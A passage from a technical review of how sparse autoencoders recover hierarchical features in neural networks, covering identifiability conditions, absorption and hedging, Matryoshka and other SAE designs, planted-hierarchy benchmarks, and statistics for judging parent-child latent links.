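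The remedy that the paper proposes starts from a classical condition, the restricted isometry property. If z lists the strengths of the active latents and D is the dictionary, the length of the rebuilt vector should be close to the length of z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

When all the active latents are at right angles, δ is 0. If two of them have a similarity of 0.72, δ is at least 0.72. The classical restricted isometry property has to hold for every combination of k latents, which nobody can check when there are thousands of latents. Nelson and colleagues define an approximate restricted isometry property, which has to hold only for combinations that occur in the data. Each combination consists of the latents that are active on either of two inputs, so one can estimate the property from a sample.

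How a hierarchy affects δ depends on what its directions represent. A refinement at right angles to its parent adds nothing to δ, but a direction for the child's whole representation can add a lot because it can be similar to the parent. *Displacement Geometry* found an average similarity of 0.72 between such directions and the parent.

The main theorem shows that two SAEs nearly agree in both dictionary and activations if they satisfy the approximate condition, the data are rich and diverse enough, and the reconstruction error is small enough. With 40 active latents, the paper's formula permits an error of only around 1% of an activation vector's length, even if all the directions are at right angles to each other. The SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and DINOv2 had mean squared errors between about 0.15 and 0.24 for vectors of length 1, which corresponds to errors of 40–50% of the length. The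 theorem identifies properties that should help, but it doesn't apply to the SAEs in the paper's own experiments with real models. Wang and colleagues also cite a more traditional uniqueness result for SAEs that activate exactly k latents, but it requires perfect reconstruction.

### Why a perfect child loses the guarantee

The assumption about rich data, which the paper calls "sufficient richness", creates a particular difficulty for hierarchies. Let S and S′ be the sets of latents active on two independently drawn inputs. For every latent i, there must be some chance that

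S ∩ S′ = {i}

meaning that the two inputs have latent i in common and no other. The assumption also has a second part, about pairs of inputs with no latents in common, but when the team wrote out the proof for the proof checker Lean, the first part turned out to be sufficient.

Suppose a child c is never active without its parent p. If S and S′ both contain c, they must also both contain p, so their intersection can never be {c} and the assumption fails for c. In a tree of strict implications, it fails for every latent except those at the top. For example, it fails for "dog" because "animal" is always active with it, and for "labrador" because "dog" and "animal" are always active with it.

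In the proof, the active latents on each input span a subspace. When two inputs share only one latent, their subspaces intersect in a line, which gives that latent's direction. For example, comparing a labrador image with a poodle image can isolate "dog". Two labrador images share both "dog" and "labrador", so their subspaces intersect in at least a plane, and the plane alone doesn't determine which line in it is "labrador".

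This removes a guarantee but doesn't prove that the dictionary is not unique. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so an SAE might still reach the same answer every time for some other reason. Data can determine a hierarchy in some psychometric models. In *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models*, Gu and Xu (2019) study tests in which some skills are prerequisites for others, so nobody has the later skill without the earlier one. They derive conditions under which the pattern of right and wrong answers determines both the order of the skills and the skills each question requires. Their models are much more constrained than an SAE, with yes-or-no skills whose number is known in advance.

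Even in such a model, a hierarchy can make it impossible to tell which skills a question requires. If nobody can multiply without being able to add, then a question that requires only multiplication divides people in exactly the same way as one that requires both skills. The answers to a question that requires multiplication therefore can't, by themselves, show whether it also requires addition.

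SAEs have the same ambiguity in the direction of the child. Suppose that an image gives the "dog" direction p a strength of 2 and a "labrador" refinement c, at right angles to it, a strength of 1. The activation vector is 2p + c. Replace c with the mixed direction (p + c)/√2, and the vector becomes

1 × p + √2 × (p + c)/√2 = 2p + c

The fit is still exact and still uses two latents. The same exchange works on every labrador image where "dog" is at least as strong as the refinement, and it doesn't affect images without a labrador. If an SAE only had to limit the number of active latents and keep reconstruction error low, the data would not determine how much of "dog" belongs in "labrador".

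Other parts of the training can decide between the two versions, but they favour different ones. The usual sparsity term favours the mixed version, because its strengths add up to 2.41 instead of 3. The extra term that Nelson and colleagues add to their SAEs to improve δ favours right angles. Two sensible training rules could therefore give the same network different children, and agreement among many runs under one rule would not show which child the network uses. If "dog" and the refinement are always equally strong, as in the earlier example of splitting, the mixed latent is enough by itself and the implication disappears from the activations.

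Imperfect hierarchies are more likely to satisfy the richness assumption. If the parent is active on 90% of the child's inputs, 19% of random pairs of the child's inputs include at least one without the parent, and some of these pairs may share only the child. At 99% coverage, the figure is 2%. Absorption lowers coverage, so it could help a dictionary meet the conditions for uniqueness while making it a worse description of the network.

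### Scores that the loadings do not determine

The first theorem on SAEs is related to what psychologists call factor-score indeterminacy. Rotational indeterminacy concerns the loadings, but even after an analyst has fixed the loadings, the data do not determine each person's score on a factor. With p tests and m factors, each person has p observed scores but m + p unknowns, because every test score also includes a part that the shared factors don't explain.

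Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, reviews the problem and derives a measure of it that Louis Guttman published in 1955. Let ρ be the correlation between a factor and the best estimate of it from the tests. If the factor has a variance of 1, the estimate has a variance of ρ², and the remaining 1 − ρ² has to come from something unrelated to the tests. Take any such variable s, also with a variance of 1. Then

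estimate + √(1 − ρ²) s  and  estimate − √(1 − ρ²) s

both satisfy every requirement of the factor model. Their correlation is ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1. With ρ = 0.9, which most psychologists would consider a good result, two equally valid sets of scores can correlate as low as 0.62. At ρ = 0.71 they can be completely unrelated.

In the four-test example, each factor has two tests with loadings of 0.8, which gives ρ = 0.88 and a minimum correlation of 0.56. Ten such tests per factor would raise the minimum to 0.89, and Peeters shows that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit.

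People disagree about how troubling this is. The statistician David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is only ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, which we can express as a range of likely scores. Peeters replies that this describes the problem without solving it, because the same loadings are compatible with factors that give the same people quite different scores. On that view, the loadings cannot strictly determine what a factor means.

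The parallel with SAEs is only partial. A trained SAE assigns every input a definite set of activations, but a different encoder for the same dictionary could assign different ones. The encoders often differ in which latents they activate, as with the point (1, 1), whereas Guttman's alternative scores vary continuously. The remedy is also hard to apply to SAEs. Peeters assumes fewer than half as many factors as observed variables and then lets the number of variables grow. An SAE for CLIP has eight times as many latents as there are numbers in the activation vector it reads, and researchers cannot add numbers to a finished network's activations as psychologists can add tests to a battery.

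### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that findings about a network should come with an analysis of identifiability. The paper distinguishes a lack of identifiability from estimation error, such as differences between random seeds or samples. Better estimation can reduce that error, but it cannot show which explanation is correct when several fit equally well.

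A useful account of identifiability gives the number of active latents, the reconstruction error as a share of the activation's length, and δ for the combinations of latents that occur. The largest δ found is more informative than the average because the theorem depends on the worst case. Researchers can also count, for each child, the pairs of inputs that share it and no other latent. If another latent is active on every input where the child is active, there are no such pairs, and reporting this is better than citing a uniqueness theorem that doesn't apply. Nobody can compute the spark of a dictionary this large, so the account should list the spark condition as an assumption.

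Researchers should also state whether their claim concerns single latents or only the subspace they span. In the labrador example, replacing the child with the mixed direction leaves the plane unchanged, so researchers can claim that labrador images vary within this plane without knowing which of the two dictionaries is correct. They would need to know that to claim that the network stores "labrador" at right angles to "dog".

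Identifying a subspace is often not enough to establish a hierarchy. The four tests have the same two-dimensional factor space whether we describe them as two unrelated pairs or in terms of a general factor and a contrast. To claim that one latent is the parent of another, researchers need evidence about the individual directions or their activations. If the SAE's data can't determine these, they need other evidence, such as an intervention on the network.

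## Finding out what the extraction method adds or hides

When several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, the training objective determines which one a researcher gets. The objective can remove a hierarchy that the network has or produce one that it lacks. Both effects are hard to see in a real network, where nobody knows the true features, so it helps to start with invented features simple enough that the objective's effect can be worked out by hand.

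### How sparsity hides a parent

Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, and adds up whichever directions apply. An animal appears in 10% of the inputs. A dog appears in 3%, always together with "animal". The activation is therefore "animal" on 7% of inputs, "animal + dog" on 3%, and zero on the rest. Two dictionaries rebuild every input exactly:

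| | {animal, dog} | {animal, animal + dog} |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on a dog image | both | only "animal + dog" |
| Active latents per input | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Sum of strengths per input | 0.13 | 0.112 |
| Activation coverage of the child by "animal" | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of the two directions | 0 | 0.71 |

The value 0.112 is 0.07 × 1 + 0.03 × √2, with the same diagonal direction as in the earlier labrador example. The second dictionary is sparser, whether measured by the number of active latents or by their total strength. But its "animal" latent does not activate on any dog, so a coverage test finds no link between the two latents, although the link in this network is perfect. This is absorption, a special case of Dorrell's theorem about the standard objective.

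The "animal" latent can be inactive on a dog because an SAE uses two directions for each latent. The decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The encoder uses a separate direction to calculate the latent's strength from the activation, and sets negative results to zero. If the encoder direction for "animal" is animal − dog, an ordinary animal gives a strength of 1 and a dog gives 1 − 1 = 0. The decoder direction is still pure "animal", so a researcher who looks only at decoder directions won't see the problem.

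Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that absorption also pays by degrees. Suppose the child latent takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, and the parent's strength on the child's inputs falls to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is exact for every δ between 0 and 1, and the sum of strengths per input is

P(parent and child) × (2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

In the dog example, the loss falls steadily from 0.13 to 0.10. It ends at 0.10 instead of 0.112 because the proof lets the child's direction grow longer than 1. Every increase in absorption lowers the loss, so there is no minimum partway where training would settle.

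### Finding absorption in a language model

The same team found absorption in SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2 2B. They studied latents that seemed to detect the first letter of a word, because the correct letter is known for every word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that detects the letter directly from the activations. The probe shows what information is available to an SAE.

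Latent 6510 looked like a detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and recall, the share of correct cases on which it is active. The latent did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could name it. Latent 1085, which responded to "short" in its various spellings, was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal.

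To test whether the model used this contribution, the team switched off latents and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the other letters' scores. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter S from latent 1085, which anyone would have labelled "short".

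The absorption rate turns this case into a measurement:

1. For each letter, find the latent or latents that together work best as a detector.
2. Collect the words on which all of these are silent but the probe is right.
3. On each such word, estimate the effect of switching off each active latent.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
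5. Divide the count by the number of words that the probe gets right.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and they expect the rate to be an underestimate because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the parent is only weakened. The measurement also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already copied the letter to a later position in the text. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

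Their experiments with invented features include examples of the weaker cases. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, its latent often stayed weakly active to correct the reconstruction, in one example at a strength of 0.22 where the true value was 1. In another experiment, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then had a strength of 0.67 when both features were present and 1 when the parent appeared alone. A coverage test that counts any activity above zero would pass both parents. Grandien and colleagues treat this gradual weakening as a separate fault, soft absorption, and found that both forms of absorption damage the hierarchies of SAEs trained on images.

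Zero coverage is therefore poor evidence that two concepts are unrelated. If two latents are never active together but point in similar directions, as in the right-hand column of the table, it is worth training a probe for the suspected parent and looking for gaps. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between encoder and decoder might help recover hidden hierarchies, but warn that the mismatch could have other causes.

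### Making part of the dictionary work alone

The Matryoshka SAE attacks absorption through the objective. It has to rebuild each input several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary, and training adds up the errors:

‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all latents)‖²

The early latents get no help from later ones, so they have to be useful on as many inputs as possible.

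In the dog example, suppose the smallest prefix contains only the "animal" latent. With the dictionary {animal, dog}, this latent is active on dogs and leaves only the "dog" part unexplained. The squared error is 1 on 3% of inputs, or 0.03 on average. With {animal, animal + dog}, the latent is inactive on dogs, so the whole activation is left unexplained. Its squared length is 2, which makes the average error 0.06. If the sparsity penalty also applies to each prefix, {animal, dog} has the lower total loss as long as the sparsity weight λ is below about 0.63.

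Whether this fixes absorption depends on where the prefix ends. If the smallest prefix has room for both latents, the dictionaries with and without absorption both reconstruct the input exactly, and sparsity favours absorption again. One version of the Matryoshka SAE draws the prefix lengths at random during training so that the boundary varies. For Gemma 2 2B, however, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses fixed prefixes, the smallest with 2,048 of the 65,536 latents, because these scored slightly better.

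On the first-letter task, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a common SAE type that keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed about three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

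These results are good evidence that the nested objective recovers parent features that an ordinary SAE would hide. First letters are a favourable case, though, because probes had already shown that the activations contain first-letter information. The results don't show what the objective does with features that have no parent.

### How the same objective can invent a parent

Consider two features that are correlated but not nested, such as "fork" and "knife". They again have length 1 and are at right angles. Among the inputs, 5% contain only a fork, 5% only a knife, 5% both, and the rest neither. The network has no direction for cutlery in general.

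If the smallest prefix has room for one latent, "fork" alone leaves a squared error of 1 on the 10% of inputs with a knife, for an average error of 0.10. The diagonal direction (fork + knife)/√2 exactly reconstructs inputs with both and leaves a squared error of 0.5 on inputs with only one. Its average error is 0.05, the lowest that any single direction can achieve here.

What is left of a fork after the diagonal has done its part is half of fork − knife. If the dictionary has two more latents, they can fill the gaps exactly by learning the two contrasts. The strengths are then:

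| Input | Share of inputs | (fork + knife)/√2 | (fork − knife)/√2 | (knife − fork)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork only | 5% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Knife only | 5% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Both | 5% | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

These latents pass all the usual tests for a tree. The diagonal latent is active whenever either contrast is, each contrast is active on only a third of the diagonal's inputs, and the two contrasts are never active together. Both contrasts are also at right angles to the diagonal, their apparent parent. Anyone labelling the latents from example images would probably put "cutlery" at the top, with "fork" and "knife" beneath it, and would find the result convincing.

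Training an ordinary SAE doesn't favor this tree, because the dictionary {fork, knife} also reconstructs every input and uses 0.20 active latents per input instead of 0.25. The tree appears because the smallest prefix has only one latent to represent both fork and knife.

This is an idealised calculation, not an observation of a real SAE. It leaves out the constant offset and any sparsity penalty on the prefixes, and it assumes the dictionary has a spare latent. In practice the smallest prefix has hundreds or thousands of latents, so the pressure applies to features that don't get their own latent.

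In this calculation, the false parent is twice as strong when neither child is active as when one is, because the inputs that activate only the parent contain both a fork and a knife. A genuine parent such as "animal" should not be stronger on animals that match none of its children than on dogs, so this pattern suggests a false parent. Opposite child directions are a weaker sign, since two refinements of a genuine parent can also point in opposite directions.

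### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated the underlying effect in SAEs that are too narrow for the features in their data. They trained an SAE with one latent on a parent and a child feature at right angles. The parent was present in 25% of inputs, and the child in a fifth of those and no others. The latent's direction was a mixture, with about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. Calculating the best single direction by the method used for the fork and knife gives a ratio of 0.24, close to the trained latent's.

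They call this hedging, because a latent that represents one feature perfectly leaves a larger total error than one that represents both imperfectly. It differs from absorption in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Features involved | Both have their own latent | One has no latent |
| Effect on the parent latent | Gaps in its activity | Part of another feature mixed in |
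| Gets worse when the SAE is | Wider | Narrower |
| Requires | A hierarchy | Only a correlation |

When the features were merely correlated, a stronger sparsity penalty sometimes kept the latent from mixing them. In one experiment, the second feature was present in 20% of inputs with the first feature and 10% of inputs without it. The latent mixed the two when the penalty's weight was 0.001 but not when it was 0.1, because a mixed latent is also active on inputs that have only the second feature, and a stronger penalty discourages this extra activity. When the second feature was instead less common alongside the first than without it, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. SAEs with a latent for each feature learned both correctly despite the correlations.

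The small prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, so Chanin and colleagues conclude that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. Even in the dog example, the best single direction is roughly 0.94 × animal + 0.35 × dog, which has a prefix error of 0.019, compared with 0.03 for "animal" alone. If the whole dictionary has only two latents, this tilt toward "dog" is limited because it worsens the full reconstruction, but with more latents, others can compensate. The hierarchy is real in this case, but the SAE's direction for the parent differs slightly from the network's.

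To measure hedging in language models, the team trained an SAE, added 64 new latents, and continued training both the enlarged SAE and a copy without them on the same text. If an old latent had been partly representing a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from the new latent's. The team measured how much of each old latent's change lay along the new directions, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but SAEs with 65,536 still had some. In one case, a new latent represented style sheets in web pages, and its direction was removed most from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that links style sheets and other files.

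Researchers can repeat this test on a suspected parent. If adding latents removes a large part of a child's direction from the parent's, the parent's original direction was partly a product of the SAE's size. However, the test requires considerable training and cannot by itself distinguish a real parent affected by hedging from an invented one, because both will change.

Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the "balance" version of the Matryoshka SAE offsets one with the other by giving the small prefixes less weight in the objective. In a model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 left almost no distortion. In Gemma 2 2B, setting each level's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger level improved several scores over both an ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE. But Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight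 cannot always correct every parent, since the right balance depends on how often each child appears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### What other SAE designs build in

The H-SAE's design guarantees both that a child is active only when its parent is and that two children of the same parent are never active together. It keeps the k strongest parents, projects the activation into a separate small space for each, and lets only the strongest child in that space contribute. Complete coverage and mutually exclusive siblings would be informative in an ordinary SAE, but in the H-SAE they are no evidence about the network. The Tree SAE switches off any child whose parent is inactive, so complete coverage is no evidence there either.

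The H-SAE also penalises the error that remains when only the parents are used, with a weight of 0.1. This resembles a weak Matryoshka prefix, so there should be pressure to merge forks and knives here too if the parents' level is too small. The design doesn't force children to refine their parent's concept, so examples where they do count as evidence, if they are typical. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* shows a "marriage" parent with children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The incoherent children that Grandien and colleagues found suggest that such examples often aren't typical.

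A matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) tends to pick directions at right angles to each other, because it matches each new direction to the part of the input still unexplained, which is at right angles to the last direction picked. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that directions in MP-SAE dictionaries overlap more overall than those in ordinary SAEs, but that the latents active on any one input overlap less. Right angles between co-active latents in an MP-SAE are therefore weak evidence that the network itself keeps the levels of a hierarchy at right angles.

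Picking the best match does not rule out absorption either. If the dictionary contains "animal + dog", a dog image matches it with a strength of 1.41, against 1 for "animal", so the MP-SAE picks "animal + dog" and nothing is left to reconstruct. With only one step per input, the dictionary {animal, animal + dog} reconstructs every input exactly, while {animal, dog} leaves an error of 0.03. With two steps both are exact, so the reconstruction error cannot be used to choose between them.

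### Trees from clustering and factor sequences

Agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups, returns a tree for any data. The analyst must also choose how to measure the distance between groups, and this choice can change the tree.

Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, have no hierarchy among them, but two common clustering методs build different trees from them. Single linkage, which uses the distance between the closest members of two groups, joins 0 and 1, then adds 2.1, then 3.3, so one point splits off at each level of the tree. Complete linkage, which uses the farthest members, joins 0 with 1 and 2.1 with 3.3, then joins the pairs, so the tree has two branches of two points each. A researcher could give either tree sensible labels.

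The cophenetic correlation measures how well a tree reproduces the original distances. It compares the distance between each pair of points with the height at which the tree joins them, and equals 1 if the tree is exact. For the four points it is 0.58 with single linkage and 0.63 with complete linkage. A published tree should include this correlation, because the drawing alone doesn't show how good the fit is.

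In 2006 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg proposed a method for building a hierarchy from the top down. The analyst extracts one component from a set of test scores, then two rotated components from the same scores, then three, and so on. The analyst then correlates the components at each level with those at the next and draws the strong correlations as branches. The result looks as if a general trait divides into narrower ones.

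Some of those branches are inevitable. If the analyst uses principal components and keeps the rotated ones uncorrelated, each component is an exact weighted sum of the components one level down, so its squared correlations with them add up to 1. When one component splits into two, at least one of the correlations must be 0.71 or stronger, whatever the tests measure.

In the four-test example from the previous section, the correlation between the pairs is only 0.05. The first component is the spurious general one, and rotation at the second level recovers the two pairs. Each pair's component correlates with the first component at 0.71, so the diagram misleadingly shows a general trait with two strong branches, although the pairs have almost nothing in common.

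In 2023 Miriam Forbes revised the method. In her version, the analyst correlates the components at all levels, not just neighbouring ones, then removes components that repeat one from another level or look like artefacts of the extraction. This removes levels that exist only because the analyst kept extracting components. It does not change the arithmetic that connects the top component to the rest, so the evidence for a general trait still has to come from elsewhere, such as the correlations between tests in different groups.

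Researchers do something similar when they train SAEs of increasing size and connect their latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* includes such a sequence, with 30 to 10,000 latents per SAE, for a small model trained on children's stories. One latent in the 300-latent SAE responded to female words and names, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in the 1,000-latent SAE no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. The exact rule about squared correlations does not apply to SAEs, because a small SAE's latents need not be sums of a larger one's. But all the SAEs in a sequence reconstruct the same activations, so we should expect some resemblance between levels even if the model has no hierarchy.

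### Tests with planted hierarchies

Running an extraction method on artificial activations with a known hierarchy directly shows what the method adds or hides. The early tests were small. The Matryoshka SAE recovered a tree of features in 20 dimensions almost exactly, while a standard SAE absorbed the parents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* planted 11 top-level concepts and gave three of them three children each, for a total of 20. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs again absorbed parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative similarities that were not in the data. Hedging would have this effect, because when a parent latent contains a little of every child, each child latent has to subtract its siblings.

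Only the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the relations within them, as long as siblings did not overlap too much. This is less impressive because the planted directions in different levels were at right angles to each other, which is the structure the MP-SAE is designed for. The paper presents the MP-SAE as a tool for one kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can be active only when its parent is, at most one of a parent's children can be active at a time, and a child's activation is stronger when its parent's is. Features across the whole set are weakly correlated, some are active far more often than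 others, and about 34 are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features.

The benchmark matches each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction and scores how well the latent's activity predicts that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to make up most of the SAEs' shortfall. Every feature in the benchmark was a direction, so these errors can't be explained by the common defence that SAEs fail on language models because real features are not directions.

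The MP-SAE reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which makes the features overlap more, every other type of SAE explained less of the variance. The MP-SAE explained more, even though its latents matched the true features less well, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right parents, and success with 20 concepts doesn't show that the method will work with thousands.

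The ranking stayed the same with trees six levels deep and two children per parent. Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered F1 and mostly improved the reconstruction, as one would expect if latents were mixing correlated features. The effect was small, which is somewhat reassuring about correlated features such as forks and knives. But it may be small only because hierarchy and overlap had already caused most of the errors, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect.

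Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision. A parent that is active more often will cover more of its true children, but also more unrelated latents. Two hierarchies built with the same coverage threshold are therefore hard to compare if their SAEs differ in how many latents are active.

The benchmark's main gap for studying hierarchies is that it scores features one at a time and not the links between them. Suppose an "animal" latent is active on 80% of animals and on nothing else. Its F1 is 0.89, about the average of the best SAEs. That F1 is the same whether the missing 20% are all the dogs, which makes its coverage of "dog" zero, or are random, which leaves coverage of about 80% for every child. Testing a method for finding hierarchies would require running the whole procedure on the planted data and counting the true links it recovers and the false ones it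 reports. The 5,504 features outside the trees would be useful for counting false links, because any parent the method assigns to them is wrong.

A measure of hierarchy should pass the kind of test that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets up for existing benchmarks. The test uses 35 SAEs trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data, along with SAEs with random weights, one whose decoder directions have been shuffled among the latents, and a perfect "oracle" that has the true directions and activations of the first 4,096 features. Shuffling the decoder leaves the encoder unchanged, so a tree based only on which latents are active together would stay the same, and its score could not reveal that every direction was wrong.

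Tests on planted data can only detect problems that someone thought to plant. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go. If a method fails on planted hierarchies, there is little reason to trust the ones it finds in a real network, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a network whose features are arranged differently.

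## Measuring the links between parent and child features

The true links in a real network are unknown, so researchers judge a claimed link by measuring how often and how strongly the two latents are active together, and whether their directions agree. A high value is little evidence of a link unless it is compared with the value for unrelated latents, which can also be high.

### What coverage is worth

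If two latents have nothing to do with each other, activation coverage is

coverage = P(parent and child) / P(child) = P(parent)

The chance level is therefore the parent's firing rate, the share of all inputs on which it is active. A latent that is active on 95% of inputs will pass a 90% threshold as the parent of almost any unrelated latent.

A lower threshold lets less frequent latents qualify as parents by chance. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of more than 420,000 astrophysics and machine learning abstracts, and considered a link whenever coverage exceeded 10%. At that threshold, a latent active on a fifth of the abstracts would cover most others by chance. Even a much less frequent latent can qualify if the child is rare. If a child is active on 15 abstracts, a parent needs to be active on only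 two of them, and an unrelated latent with a firing rate of 1% does this about 1% of the time. The largest SAE had 9,216 latents, so if all of them fired at that rate, such a child would have almost 90 accidental parents. The team then kept only the strongest links that form a tree, which removed many of the weak ones.

They then drew each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one. Coverage always gives the same direction, because for any latents A and B

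(coverage of B by A) / (coverage of A by B) = P(A) / P(B)

Swapping a frequent parent with a rare child therefore lowers coverage, even if the two are unrelated. The team's measure of family structure has a similar weakness. It divides the average co-occurrence of parents with their children by the average co-occurrence among the children. The median ratio was about 11 for the smallest astrophysics SAE, but a parent eleven times as frequent as its children would give that value by chance.

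Dividing coverage by the parent's firing rate corrects for chance, but it doesn't remove every bad link. The dense latent in *Tree SAE*, active on 20% of tokens, had perfect coverage of most other latents, five times the chance level. Its direction was close to the first principal component of the activations, so it may respond to something very general that the tokens it fires on share. The association is probably real, but a parent without a discernible meaning isn't useful in a hierarchy of concepts.

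The "time" latent gained its political child because it was faintly active on the child's inputs, which is a different fault. The weighted version that Grandien and colleagues use wouldn't help, because its weights are the child's activation strengths, not the parent's. Ignoring faint parent activity would also remove genuine parents that absorption has weakened. Reporting how strongly the parent activates on the child's inputs, compared with the parent's other inputs, is better.

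Both examples come from Tree SAEs, but the paper also reports a Matryoshka latent with two children above 98% coverage, one of which represented something unrelated. Coverage is still somewhat informative, since in ordinary SAEs the children with the highest coverage were also the most likely to pass the paper's test of direction.

### Masked cosine similarity

Masked cosine similarity compares how strongly two latents activate across tokens. It computes the cosine similarity between their activations on the tokens where the first latent is active, does the same for the tokens where the second is active, and keeps the larger value. For its tree diagrams, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses a directed version that includes only the tokens where the child is active. It multiplies this similarity by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's,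 and requires the product to be at least 0.6.

If one records only whether each latent is active, the directed version without this scaling is coverage in another form. Suppose the child is active on n tokens and the parent on m of those. The child's list is then all ones and the parent's has m ones, so

similarity = m / (√n × √m) = √(m/n) = √coverage

A threshold of 0.6 on this version therefore accepts coverage as low as 0.36. Using the actual strengths doesn't solve the problem of faint parents, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale. A parent with a constant strength of 0.01 on the child's tokens perfectly matches a child with a constant strength of 1. The scaling factor doesn't solve the problem either, because it uses each latent's maximum over all tokens.

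*Tree SAE* compares four versions of the formula, with or without strengths and with or without scaling. The unscaled yes-or-no version produced the most links that passed the paper's own test, and the scaled version with strengths produced the fewest. The choice of formula can therefore change the tree considerably.

The way a hierarchy is drawn can also affect its apparent structure. When several parents pass the threshold, the Matryoshka diagrams place the child under only the best match, which turns a graph into a tree. The paper presents the diagrams as targeted explorations of possible absorption and warns against reading them as a full picture of the model's structure.

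### Adding a test of direction

Co-activation is little evidence of whether two latents have similar directions. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that even with perfect reconstruction, a pair of latents from two different SAEs can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and identical activations. A direction test can therefore reject pairs that coverage accepts.

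The "reconstruction condition" in *Tree SAE* is such a test. A linear probe learns to separate the tokens that activate the child from all others, and its weights give a direction d* for the child's concept. With dₚ and d꜀ as the directions of the parent and child, all of length one, the score is

S = min(d* · d꜀, d* · dₚ)

If parent and child are at right angles, S can't exceed about 0.71. Pairs with perfect coverage were nearly at right angles on average, with an absolute similarity between parent and child of only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary one, so in practice the scale doesn't run to 1.

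This score ruled out the political child of the "time" latent, but it isn't enough without coverage. For a latent that responded to "Monday", the "time" parent's direction was only the third most similar to the probe. Second was a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", which isn't a sensible parent for "Monday".

The score also depends on how one trains the probe. In the earlier example, "animal" and "dog" are at right angles. A probe that separates dogs from everything else by the widest possible margin points along "dog" alone, since "animal" doesn't distinguish dogs from other animals. The genuine parent then scores 0. If d* is instead the difference between the average activation on dogs and on all other inputs, the pair scores 0.68. The invented "cutlery" parent, which combined "fork" and "knife", scores almost the same with its "fork" child, 0 with the widest margin and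 0.62 with the averages. The condition can filter out unrelated pairs, but it doesn't reliably separate a genuine parent from one the SAE built by merging features.

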